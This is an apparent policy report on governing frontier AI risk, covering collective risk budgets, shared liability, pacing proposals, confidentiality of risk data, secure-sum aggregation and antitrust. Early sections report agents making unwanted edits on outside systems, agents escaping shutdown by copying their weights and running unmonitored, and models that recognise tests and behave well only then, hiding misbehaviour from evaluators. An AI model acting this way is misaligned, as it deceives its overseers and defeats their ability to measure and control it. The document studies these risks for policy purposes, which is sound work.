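Agents leave traces on other people's systems. Independent researchers, not OpenAI or a government, found the thousands of edits that OpenAI's agents made to a German wiki. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published guidance recommending that developers set up channels for outsiders to report such behaviour, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The guidance also identifies two particularly concerning ways for an agent to outlast attempts to stop it: copying its own weights and running where nobody is monitoring it. The recommended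 practices are voluntary and mainly concern training and testing.

Even checking whether an agent behaved well is difficult. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted by the Associated Press, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests would check only whether the booking was correct, so the agent would pass even if it had made a serious mistake along the way, such as opening files it had no reason to read.

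Institutes do some work after models are released. The American center's agreements allow it, and UK AISI retests models as they change. But no institute appears to regularly receive usage and misuse data from all the main developers.

### What the tests can miss

Safety institutes mostly depend on developers agreeing to share their closed models. Neither American route obliges a company to do so, though the European Commission now has legal powers to test a closed model. Open-weight models require no consent because any government can download them. An institute may therefore know most about models that are some months behind the frontier and least about the most capable unreleased ones. If a leading developer stopped cooperating, measured capability would level off even if actual capability kept rising.

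Models may also recognise that someone is testing them. According to the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, this has become more common and could let dangerous capabilities go undetected. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but recognises 40% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. The institute will measure 3%. If the next version recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate will fall to 1% although the model is no safer. A trend across developers would then show a false improvement.

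The opposite mistake matters too. In Anthropic's break-ins, models whose instructions described a simulation attacked real organisations.

A developer can also train a model on test questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises its score without making it more capable elsewhere. New test material reduces this problem. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST, the agency that houses the American center, launched a platform in July that grades models on exclusive data.

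Britain's series has a more immediate problem, which is that its tasks are nearly too easy for the best models. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and also solved the sixth after the institute lifted its limit on how much text a model could process. Six tasks are too few to show the limits of the models' ability. A model that could solve only 80% of all such tasks would still have a 26% chance of solving all six in a random sample.

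The limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task keeps results comparable over time but understates what models can do. Without it, success rates are so high that the institute can't calculate a time horizon. On the ranges, the institute allows up to 100 million tokens, and it thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that. It is building harder ranges with active defences, but changing the tasks could make old and new results hard to compare. The institute could reduce this problem by also running several older models on the new tasks.

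The largest gap is between capability and risk, because attackers also have to get past the safeguards. Bengio's update reported that skilled attackers could still get past them about half the time when given ten attempts. With that rate at each of six developers, an attacker who tried all six would succeed at least once 98% of the time if their safeguards failed independently, but only 50% of the time if the same attacks worked on all of them or none. An institute would have to try the same attacks on all six to find out which is closer to the truth.

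The outcome then depends on how well the target is defended. Suppose criminals make 1,000 serious attempts a year to break into hospitals, and better models raise their success rate from 2% to 4%. Successful attacks double from 20 to 40 a year. If hospitals use the same models to find and repair half of their weaknesses, the number could fall back to 20, even though the attackers have much better models. The executive order sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs of this kind.

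Test scores alone also can't tell an institute whether criminals make 1,000 attempts or 10,000.

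## Setting a collective risk budget and dividing it

A government that knew the industry's combined risk would still have to set a risk budget, which means deciding how much risk to allow and how to divide it among developers.

### From a total to a share

The government would first set the total risk budget, for example a 1% chance each year that any frontier model contributes to an event that kills at least 1,000 people. It would measure the risk from everything developers do in the same unit, so that selling access to a chatbot and running an unreleased model on company servers would each count as some fraction of a percentage point. It would then give each developer a share of the budget, have assessors estimate how much of that share the developer is using, and act against any developer that exceeds it.

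With a collective budget of 1% a year and independent risks, the formula for the chance of at least one catastrophe gives each of five developers about 0.20%, or each of eight about 0.13%. Dividing 1% by the number of developers gives almost the same shares, 0.2% and 0.125%. A regulator would do better to use the simple division, because the total risk can't exceed the sum of the shares, whether or not the risks are independent.

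Suppose one of the five companies puts the yearly risk from its chatbot at 0.08% and from its internal AI agents at 0.05%, which leaves 0.07 percentage points of its 0.2% share. It then publishes a model's weights, which adds a risk of 0.04% a year. That risk counts against its share in every later year too, because the company can't recall the copies. If it published a similar model the next year, its total would reach 0.21%, which is over its share.

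Newcomers make the budget harder to divide. If a sixth company arrives when the first five are using their full shares, and the regulator gives it 0.2% as well, the total rises to 1.2%. If the regulator keeps the total at 1%, each share falls to 0.167%, and the first five companies must cut their risk by a sixth. Three newcomers would force a cut of three-eighths. Holding back a reserve would help. If the first five got 0.16% each, a sixth could get the same share without anyone having to cut.

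Suppose one of the five companies creates risk at a rate of 0.5% a year while the others keep to 0.2%. The total would reach 1.3%, and the offender would use up its yearly share by late May, so an assessment each December would come too late. The regulator could deduct the excess from the company's future shares, but 0.3 points is a year and a half's allowance, and the public would already have borne the risk. It could cut the other four companies' shares to 0.125% each, but that would punish companies that had complied. Restricting the offender's models at once is fairer. To do that, the regulator would need a power like the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act, but one it could use without showing that a single model presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

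### Proposals for AI

Few people have proposed an explicit risk budget for AI developers. The closest proposal is *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One of its four options is a legal limit on each company's risk, such as "less than 1% existential risk per month", where the main danger is an irreversible takeover by AI.

The group derives that figure from an estimate of total risk. As an illustration, it assumes that going from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at nearly every mental task would take 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of takeover. It guesses that good regulation could lower the chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Dividing that among three companies gives roughly 1% per company per month.

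A limit of 1% a month for each of three companies roughly keeps to 40% over 18 months, producing a 42% chance of takeover. But slowing development would lengthen the period, and over 30 months the same limit would allow a chance of about 60%. Keeping to 40% would then require a limit of 0.57% a month. A fourth company would raise the 18-month figure to just over 51%. The limit therefore works as a budget only if somebody tightens it whenever the period lengthens or a company joins.

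A monthly limit also controls total risk only loosely. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer under a risk ceiling of about 4.9% a month, which would permit a 77% chance of catastrophe over 30 months. Under a policy that put safety research first, the simulated risk was 2% to 8%, because the monthly risk stayed well below the ceiling most of the time. Gan notes that a budget for cumulative risk would limit the probability of catastrophe directly.

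Other authors use similar terms for different things. *CENTRY* (2026) defines a risk budget for a single AI system as the sum of the risks allowed for its datasets, hardware and models. That could help a developer manage its own share of a collective budget, but it doesn't divide the budget between companies.

### Rules for dividing the total

Pollution control offers an established model. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) contrasts two kinds of programme. Under cap-and-trade, a regulator fixes total emissions, lowers the total every year, and distributes allowances that companies can trade. Under a credit programme, the regulator sets a baseline for each company, and total emissions can still rise as the economy grows. Developers' own risk thresholds resemble the credit programme, because each new developer adds another allowance. The paper does propose tradable allowances for AI, but they would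 cover the computing power that companies use to serve consumers and are meant to improve efficiency.

The table divides a 1% budget among five invented developers. The largest has 40% of the industry's computing power and the smallest has 5%. The largest had four serious safety failures last year, and the others had one each.

| Rule | Largest developer | Smallest developer | Incentive | Fairness |
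|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.20% | 0.20% | A company gains by splitting in two | A small laboratory gets as much as a company with a billion users |
| Computing power | 0.40% | 0.05% | A company gains by buying more chips | Established companies keep their lead |
| Safety record (half the share for twice the failures) | 0.06% | 0.24% | Companies gain by preventing failures, or by hiding them | Newcomers have no record, and large companies run more tests |
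| Auction | What it buys | What it buys | Every bit of risk costs money | Rich companies can outbid careful ones |

One argument for dividing the risk budget in proportion to computing power is that a company that serves more people may also produce more benefit. But this method rewards companies for expanding the activity that creates the danger. Dividing the budget by safety record gives a better incentive if the regulator counts failures per million test runs and treats a company that reports its own failures more leniently than one whose failures outsiders discover.

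Tradable permits would let companies cut risk where it is cheapest. Suppose company A can reduce its risk by 0.05 percentage points for $250 million, while the same reduction would cost company B $1 billion. If A makes the cut and sells B the permits for $600 million, both gain and total risk stays at 1%.

This works for carbon dioxide because a tonne does the same damage wherever it is emitted. AI risks aren't interchangeable in that way. If B's model is already the one that informed attackers choose, letting B loosen its safeguards adds to the danger, while A's improvement may prevent very little. And if A's reduction isn't real, the official total will still be 1% after the sale, but the actual total will be 1.05%. Equal shares with a reserve, adjusted for outside test results, would be easier to start with. Trading should wait until assessors can measure risk well enough for a permit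 to represent a known amount of it.

### Shared residual liability

A risk budget requires probability estimates before anything has gone wrong. The main substitute is *shared residual liability*, which assigns payment for damage after it happens. Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) proposes that when a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers must pay the rest. The proposal is modeled on American state guaranty associations, through which insurance companies cover claims against an insurer that has failed.

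Each company would pay a share of the bill based on its risk, and the formula for measuring that risk might include computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, already charges banks based on a mix of financial and risk measures. More computing power would raise a developer's bill under this scheme, but it would raise the developer's allowance if a risk budget were divided by computing power.

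Suppose company A causes $500 billion of damage and can pay only $100 billion. Four other companies owe the remaining $400 billion, and B's share is 30%, or $120 billion. If A has a 0.5% chance each year of causing this disaster, B's expected cost is $600 million a year. An audit that lowered A's chance to 0.3% would save B an expected $240 million a year, so B has a strong reason to insist on one. Friedman expects companies to respond with joint safety agreements, shared safety techniques and mutual insurance, which many large American law firms already have.

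The companies may still wait for each other to act. In this example, B's audit would save the other three companies a combined $560 million a year at no cost to them. The companies could agree to share the cost of audits, and Friedman suggests writing an antitrust exemption into the statute to protect such agreements.

The best-known objection is *moral hazard*, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will pay. Friedman's simplest answer is that rivals pay nothing until the responsible company has used up its own resources. But bankruptcy could send a developer's staff and models to a less careful owner, so Friedman also considers an earlier trigger, such as a fixed sum of damages, with the rivals' payments treated as loans that the responsible company must repay. Friedman adds that moral hazard already exists, because a company that can't pay leaves the cost with its victims. Rivals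 would at least be able to object before any harm occurs.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) disputes the premise that major AI developers would be unable to pay for the harm they cause, finding little evidence for it. Whether they could pay depends largely on the size of the disaster. Friedman cites estimates of $125 billion in damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion in costs to the United States from the coronavirus pandemic. A company that could raise $300 billion could pay for a disaster like Katrina by itself. Five such companies could together pay $1.5 trillion, less than a tenth of the cost of the pandemic. Sharing liability therefore matters most for disasters larger than Katrina and smaller than the pandemic, and it provides no compensation for human extinction.

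The scheme also depends on ordinary liability law, as Friedman concedes, because rivals owe nothing unless a court first holds somebody liable. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, would give courts a basis for doing so by making frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, even if they had taken care. Such harm includes 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, in one event or over any 12 months, so several smaller accidents could together qualify.

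AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests catastrophe bonds for losses too extreme for traditional insurance. Investors earn interest on these bonds but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The interest rate they demanded would give regulators an outside estimate of each developer's risk, although investors have no more data on AI catastrophes than anyone else.

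### Pacing as a limit on activity

Governments could also limit what developers do without having to agree on how dangerous it is. *Taking control* (2023) recommended a worldwide ban on training any model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, a hundredth of the threshold now in California's SB 53. Such a cap limits the size of each model but not the number of models or companies.

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to *More than 1200 AI experts call for framework to manage pace*, the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence laboratory. The signatories worried that AI systems would soon speed up AI research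 to the point where no one could evaluate the results fast enough.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei argued that developers must slow how fast they improve their models' capabilities. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the plan. Each company would first give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access so they could check its practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on safety could greatly reduce the risk, but he doesn't set a limit on the total risk.

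Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the plan the right path, according to The Business Times' opinion column *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also endorsed the plan, but said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not reduce the risk from companies' internal use.

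On 22 November Pachocki proposed common limits that no developer would cross until researchers could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He would base them partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He didn't say what the first limit should be or when it would start, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

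Governments have been much less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China. Amodei set out principles for legislation in a second essay in November. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi reads them as a minimum and doubts that Anthropic's idea of good practice is close to adequate.

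A draft bill that Anthropic has been showing lawmakers would let the government block a model only if severe harm were both foreseeable and imminent. The harm would have to exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* points out that the government could not block a model with a foreseeable risk of $900 million in damage. It also could not block ten such models from ten companies, because the test applies to each model separately.

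Gan's model illustrates the trade-off in limiting AI companies' activity. The AI Futures Project's second option would require companies to spend at least 70% of their computing power on customers and 25% on published safety research. In Gan's scenario, this delays the final stage of development by a year, whether or not the safety research succeeds. If the research achieves nothing, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models stay in use for longer. Across ten versions of the scenario in which the research helps, the rule lowers the chance by between 15 and 71 percentage points.

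A limit on risk has the opposite weakness, since the delay it causes can grow without bound. If safety research works half as well as Gan assumes, keeping to the limit requires a delay of 25 months, and if it works a quarter as well, the delay is 52 months. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need only about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. All these figures rest on the group's guesses, so the direction of the results is more reliable than their size.

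In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that the government set thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Companies that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. Fist and colleagues aren't certain that pacing this research would do more good than harm, and they want any rule to avoid putting more cautious laboratories at a disadvantage.

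### Measurement, gaming and consent

A fair criticism of a risk budget is that nobody can measure the total. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that no developer states its risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity, which is the unit a budget needs. The AI Futures Project proposes having several outside assessors estimate each company's risk and averaging their estimates, with the same weights for every company. It acknowledges that METR's existing assessments contain no such numbers.

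A regulator could count the upper end of each developer's estimated range against its share of the budget. A company with a range of 0.1% to 0.4% would then exceed a 0.2% share until it produced better evidence or safeguards, which gives companies a reason to pay for good measurement. But if the five developers could say only that their risks each lie between 0.1% and 2%, the total would be 10%, and the budget would amount to a ban on all of them. For now, a budget is more plausible for narrow threats that experts can break into steps, such as help with known chemical weapons, than for loss of control.

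Companies would also press assessors for low estimates, according to the AI Futures Project, which finds it hard to design an institution that could resist. It also worries that officials could use a subjective estimate to punish a company they disliked, whereas a limit on computing power applies to everyone equally. In the framework proposed by ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, the government would eventually assign an accredited verifier to each area of risk, so companies could no longer choose a lenient one.

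Regulators could also check the predictions behind a risk estimate against what happened. An unsigned website, *Quantified Risk Budgeting*, cites the example of finance, where models are sorted into green, yellow and red zones based on tests of their past predictions. If a developer predicted two serious unauthorised actions per million agent runs and auditors found nine, the regulator could count more risk against that developer's share of the budget. This would test the estimates for common failures, but linking those failures to a catastrophe would still require judgement.

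The hardest objection to a collective risk budget is that the government setting it accepts a chance of mass death on behalf of people without their consent. Companies already do this. Koessler and colleagues note that any decision to release a model accepts some risk, perhaps a 0.01% increase in the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that private companies must not decide alone what is safe enough. A report by the think tank CFG found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in the nuclear, aviation, food and drug industries, weighing a technology's benefits against its dangers.

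That precedent supports giving the decision to a government, but it doesn't show which number to choose. A total risk of 1% a year adds up to almost 10% over a decade. The AI Futures Project's 40% reflects what the group thinks the United States could achieve alone, and it's hard to imagine voters accepting that much risk. Collman and colleagues would instead halt any approach whose estimated risk to society exceeds its expected benefits. An American budget would also set the level of risk for people in other countries, who have no vote on it.

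## Trade secrets and confidentiality

Voters can't meaningfully consent to a level of risk they can't check, yet much of the evidence behind any estimate of total risk would be confidential. Developers withhold this evidence because rivals could profit from it or attackers could use it. These two reasons call for different protections, though company lawyers often treat them as one.

### What counts as a trade secret

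In American federal law, a trade secret is business, technical or scientific information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. It must also have economic value because other people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive similarly protects information that people in the field don't generally know, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. SB 53 mentions trade secrets several times without defining them, but a separate California statute has much the same test.

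A new training method clearly qualifies as a trade secret, but a company's number of safety incidents may not. Secrecy may spare the company embarrassment and lawsuits, but a rival couldn't use the number to build a better model. The company could argue that rivals would use the number to win customers, and a court would have to decide whether that is the kind of value the law requires.

Trade secret law doesn't stop governments from collecting secrets. The EU directive leaves in place any rule that requires companies to disclose information in the public interest. US law protects an employee who reveals a secret in confidence to an official in order to report a suspected violation of the law. But in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that the government might owe a company compensation for disclosing data that the company had submitted under an explicit guarantee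 of confidentiality. A regulator that hopes to publish developers' figures should therefore tell them so before collecting any.

### Which risk data are sensitive, and to whom

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, suggests asking whether a piece of information is proprietary and whether a leak would help someone build more capable models or misuse existing ones. The paper is about sharing among government safety institutes, but the same two questions work for an aggregate account. The table applies them to five kinds of data.

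| Data | Use to a rival | Use to an attacker | Possible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | High before release, because they show who is ahead | Low for scores, higher for the methods that drew out dangerous behaviour | Regulator at once, public summary at release |
| Safeguard weaknesses | Low | High until the developer repairs them | Only people who can repair them, then wider release |
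| Incident details | Moderate, if they reveal how a company trains or tests | High if they describe the method of attack | Cause and failed safeguard to other developers, method to very few |
| Forecasts of capability | High, because they reveal product plans | Moderate, because they show which models are worth stealing | Pooled figures only |
| Computing plans | High | Low for most attackers, higher for a hostile state | Regulator sees each plan, public sees the total |

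Thurnherr would share testing standards and incident definitions by default. Detailed reports of cyber incidents at frontier companies, and test results from before a model's release, belong in the most restricted category. Risk estimates fall in between. They could help governments agree on the danger, but an estimate that a certain model would be useful for a certain crime could encourage someone to try to steal that model. This is much less of a concern with a total for six companies, because it doesn't identify which model to steal.

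A 2025 Anthropic proposal for transparency rules would let companies redact trade secrets and confidential business information, as well as information whose disclosure would materially compromise public safety or a model's security. Companies would have to identify and briefly justify each redaction. If each one were also labeled as commercial or safety-related, a regulator could treat the two kinds differently. For example, it could let commercial redactions expire, since commercial secrets usually lose their value as technology moves on, but keep instructions for making a pathogen redacted because they stay dangerous.

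### Protections in force

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and whistleblower reports from the state's public records law, on the grounds that they may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Trade secrets are not part of this stated reason, but the bill does require that the annual report not compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

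Before passing on a report, Cal OES or the attorney general must "strongly consider" risks to the same four interests. Either can still send the report, and SB 53 doesn't require the recipient to promise confidentiality. If a federal agency received a copy, federal disclosure rules would apply instead of California's exemption.

SB 53 has stricter redaction rules for companies than for the state. A developer that redacts a document it has to publish must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as the concern behind the redaction allows, and must keep the full version for five years. Cal OES has no such duty when it leaves something out of the annual report, so legislators may not know that anything is missing.

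In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to keep what they learn confidential. The European Commission's *Recital 167* page lists what this should protect, including trade secrets, national security and the effective implementation of the Act. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for their task, and they must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. The deletion rule could make it hard to keep a standing account of risk, because the AI Office would need its old data to show whether risk rose over five years. It should therefore give trend tracking as a purpose when it first requests the data.

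A critique on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies, because a bare claim of secrecy is often enough to obstruct access while regulators have to meet a high standard. This argument seems more persuasive for publication than for the AI Office's own access, because the Act expects developers to hand over trade secrets and requires the recipient to keep them confidential. Members of the public are in a much weaker position. EU institutions can refuse a request for documents to protect commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, and the institution that receives the request is the first to judge whether there is one.

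The Freedom of Information Act applies to US federal agencies, including the center that tests AI models, but it exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, commercial information qualifies as confidential if the company actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The company no longer has to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm. An agency considering release normally has to notify the company and let it object, and the company can sue to prevent disclosure. A separate statute makes it a crime for an official to reveal trade secrets without legal authority.

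An agency could release a total of the developers' risks under these rules, because it must release the parts of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. However, the Freedom of Information Act doesn't require an agency to create a record, so nobody can use the Act to obtain a total that no agency has calculated.

### Why anonymity fails with few contributors

Suppose an official report counts seven incidents at three unnamed companies. Company A knows that it had two and has read in the press that company B had four. It can therefore work out that company C had one, which C might have preferred to keep private.

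Statistical agencies often refuse to publish a figure that comes from fewer than three contributors or that one contributor dominates. The report on the seven incidents would meet a three-contributor minimum but still reveal C's figure, because A had outside knowledge. With 300 companies, A would need to know the figures of 298 others to work out C's.

More detail makes identification easier. If the report adds that one of the seven incidents involved theft of model weights, and neither A nor B had a theft, A learns what happened to C as well. Comparing two reports can also identify a developer. If the combined yearly risk rises from 1.4% to 1.9% in a quarter when only one developer released a major model, readers will attribute the increase to that developer.

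*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, calls anonymising and combining incident data "an eminently solvable engineering problem" and expects much of the data to be less sensitive than data on cyberattacks. That is plausible for insurers, who could pool claims from thousands of businesses that use AI. But there are so few frontier developers that removing names from their reports does much less to conceal who submitted them.

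### Intermediaries, access, delay and ranges

The simplest remedy is a trusted intermediary, like the registrar of a shared register, that checks all the developers' figures, adds them up and publishes only the total. It would keep the list of company names in a different office from the reports, so that a thief would have to break into both. But one organisation would then hold information about every developer's weaknesses, and it could itself be breached. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* reports that MIT researchers raised the same concern about a third party holding companies' records of cyberattacks.

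Tiered access limits what each reader can leak. If a trick gets past the filters of three companies' models, the intermediary could give the exact wording only to those companies and the regulator. Other developers would get a general description so they could test their own filters, and the public would learn that a trick had worked on three models.

Delay suits this kind of secret too, because the wording is much less dangerous once the companies have repaired their filters. It doesn't work for an open-weight model, since nobody can repair the copies people have already downloaded. Delay can also make a disclosure less useful. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that a weakness found today may be irrelevant within months, so other developers have only a short time to benefit from hearing about it. Their list of projects the field still has to carry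 out includes privacy-preserving methods for sharing incidents. Several of them work for Irregular, the testing firm involved in this year's incidents, which sells security services to AI developers.

Publishing a range would have protected company C. If the report had said "five to nine incidents", A could have worked out only that C had at most three. Wider ranges protect companies better but are less informative. A reader who sees "five to nine" two years in a row can't tell whether incidents have nearly doubled.

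### Adding numbers that nobody reveals

Cryptographic methods can calculate a total without an intermediary. *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2011) proposes using them for banks, which treat their exposures as trade secrets even though regulators need to know the total. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, large institutions such as AIG and Lehman Brothers didn't have to give any regulator figures such as their ratio of borrowing to capital.

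Their method, a *secure sum*, works for three or more participants. Suppose three AI developers estimate their yearly risks at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points. Each developer privately sends a random number between 0 and 3 to each of the others. It then adds the numbers it received to its own risk and subtracts the ones it sent. If the result is not between 0 and 3, the developer adds or subtracts 3 until it is. Each developer then publishes its result. The paper gives these numbers without reference to AI.

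| | Developer 1 | Developer 2 | Developer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret risk | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Random numbers received | 1.1 and 0.3 | 1.4 and 2.9 | 2.1 and 2.3 |
| Random numbers sent | 1.4 and 2.1 | 1.1 and 2.3 | 0.3 and 2.9 |
| Result | −2.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Published figure | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The published figures add up to 3.6, and subtracting 3 gives the true total, 0.6. The random numbers cancel because one developer adds each of them and another subtracts it. Developer 2 can't work out Developer 1's secret 0.1 from the published 1.0, because it doesn't know which numbers Developers 1 and 3 exchanged.

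In general, if developer i has the secret xᵢ (between 0 and 1) and Rᵢⱼ is the random number that it sends to developer j, then each of m developers publishes

Sᵢ = xᵢ + ΣⱼRⱼᵢ − ΣⱼRᵢⱼ (mod m)

where "mod m" means adding or subtracting m until the result lies between 0 and m.

The same procedure can produce several of the figures needed for an aggregate account. Developers could run it once with the lower ends of their estimates and once with the upper ends to get a range for the total. If each developer entered −ln(1 − pᵢ) instead of its risk pᵢ, they could use the total T to calculate the chance of at least one catastrophe as 1 − e^(−T), assuming the risks are independent. They could also enter how many tests each outside supplier ran for them. The totals would show whether the industry depended heavily on one supplier, without revealing which companies used it.

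A sum can't identify the least protected model, which is the one that matters most when attackers can choose their target. Cryptographers can in principle compute any function of several secret numbers, including the highest, without anyone disclosing their own. But Abbe and colleagues warned that general methods may need too much computing to be practical.

A secure sum would not have protected company C either. It hides the inputs, but A could still subtract what it knew from the published total of seven. Two developers that shared their figures with each other could do the same to a third. To prevent this, developers would have to combine the secure sum with ranges, or add a little random noise to the total before anyone saw it.

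The method also can't detect lying. Abbe and colleagues accept that regulators would still need random inspections and severe penalties, but they expect banks to be more honest because guaranteed privacy removes the main reason to mislead. That argument is less convincing for AI developers, who would all benefit if a low total led the government not to regulate them.

Honest mistakes are also a problem. MIT built a system called SCRAM that uses encryption to combine companies' losses from cyberattacks. TechBeacon reports that its first run covered 50 attacks on seven large companies and identified steps that could have prevented them. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) describes SCRAM as a relatively simple prototype, limited to counting and adding, and says one firm entered its data in the wrong format. For AI, suppose five developers enter a risk of 0.2% as 0.2 and a sixth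 enters the same risk as 0.002. The total would be about 1.0% instead of 1.2%, and nobody would notice.

*Applications of Secure Multi-Party Computation in Financial Services* (2026) describes methods that let financial institutions jointly calculate standard measures of possible losses without revealing their portfolios.

No AI developers appear to have pooled risk estimates this way. The closest trial involved the non-profit OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025), the institute wanted to test a model without showing Anthropic its questions, and Anthropic wanted to keep the model's weights from the institute. They put the questions and the weights in a *secure enclave*, an isolated part of a computer that can prove which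 code it ran. The enclave ran only code that both sides had approved, and the test took under two hours.

The trial used a model (GPT-2, released in 2019) and biology questions that were already public, so it tested the procedure without risking any secrets. Beers and Toner say that using the procedure on the largest models would need significant engineering work. A pooled total would be technically much easier because it involves a handful of numbers instead of a huge model. Persuading several competitors to enter comparable estimates would be harder than the computation.

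### Candour and the public's ability to check

Confidentiality makes frank reports more likely. According to MIT News, companies hesitate to describe attacks on them because they fear for their reputation and worry that competitors will learn about their defences. Taylor Reynolds, one of the researchers behind SCRAM, calls this silence "a nice gift" to cybercriminals. A confidential channel lets defenders learn from each other. Publishing every report in full would probably lead developers to write vaguer ones. Some details, such as a working attack on a safeguard, should stay secret even if the public has an interest in knowing the total risk.

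A regulator that publishes only a total is asking people to trust it. Suppose it announces a combined yearly risk of 0.6% to 2% for six developers but has left out a company whose own upper estimate is 3%. The upper figure should be 5%, but no outsider could tell. The regulator might have left the company out for a good reason, such as an unfinished investigation, or because a high figure would be politically awkward.

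Secrecy can also favour the companies that are shown the rules, since other developers can't easily prepare for a review whose rules they haven't read. The Next Web reports in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* that more than 25 organisations from left and right have asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. The government had previewed it only with selected companies and largely excluded smaller and open-source developers.

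Publishing the method would reveal very little to attackers. A regulator could state the harm and period covered, the number of developers that contributed, the number missing, and whether each omission probably makes the total too low. It could also label each redaction as commercial or security-related, which is close to what SB 53 already requires of companies. An outside auditor with access to every input could recalculate the total and publish only whether it matched.

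Legislators could see more than the public. The Freedom of Information Act's exemptions don't allow agencies to withhold information from Congress. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill described by Tech Policy Press, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after a report of a serious incident. Legislators could then question how the department reached its conclusions while the report stayed confidential.

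Some of the individual figures could be published later. SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted documents for five years, which would make this possible for redacted figures, but it doesn't require anyone to review those documents again before the five years end.

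## Competition law

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, limits what rivals may agree on and tell each other. It therefore affects who can collect the figures for an aggregate account and whether companies may act on the total together. Even if six developers were willing to show each other their risk estimates, their lawyers might stop them.

### Why exchanging data can be unlawful

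Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts prohibit only unreasonable restraints.

A few kinds of agreement between competitors are illegal *per se*, meaning courts condemn them without considering the reasons for them. Price fixing and limits on output are the standard examples, according to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies must then show a benefit to competition, such as a better product. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by proving that a less restrictive arrangement would have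 produced the same benefit.

Courts generally apply the rule of reason to exchanges of information, unless the exchange is part of something worse, such as a price-fixing agreement. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit accusing large oil companies of exchanging data on employees' pay. The court considered how concentrated the market was and whether the data were current, specific to particular companies and hidden from the public. Frontier AI has very few leading companies, so an exchange among them carries more antitrust risk than the same exchange among many small firms.

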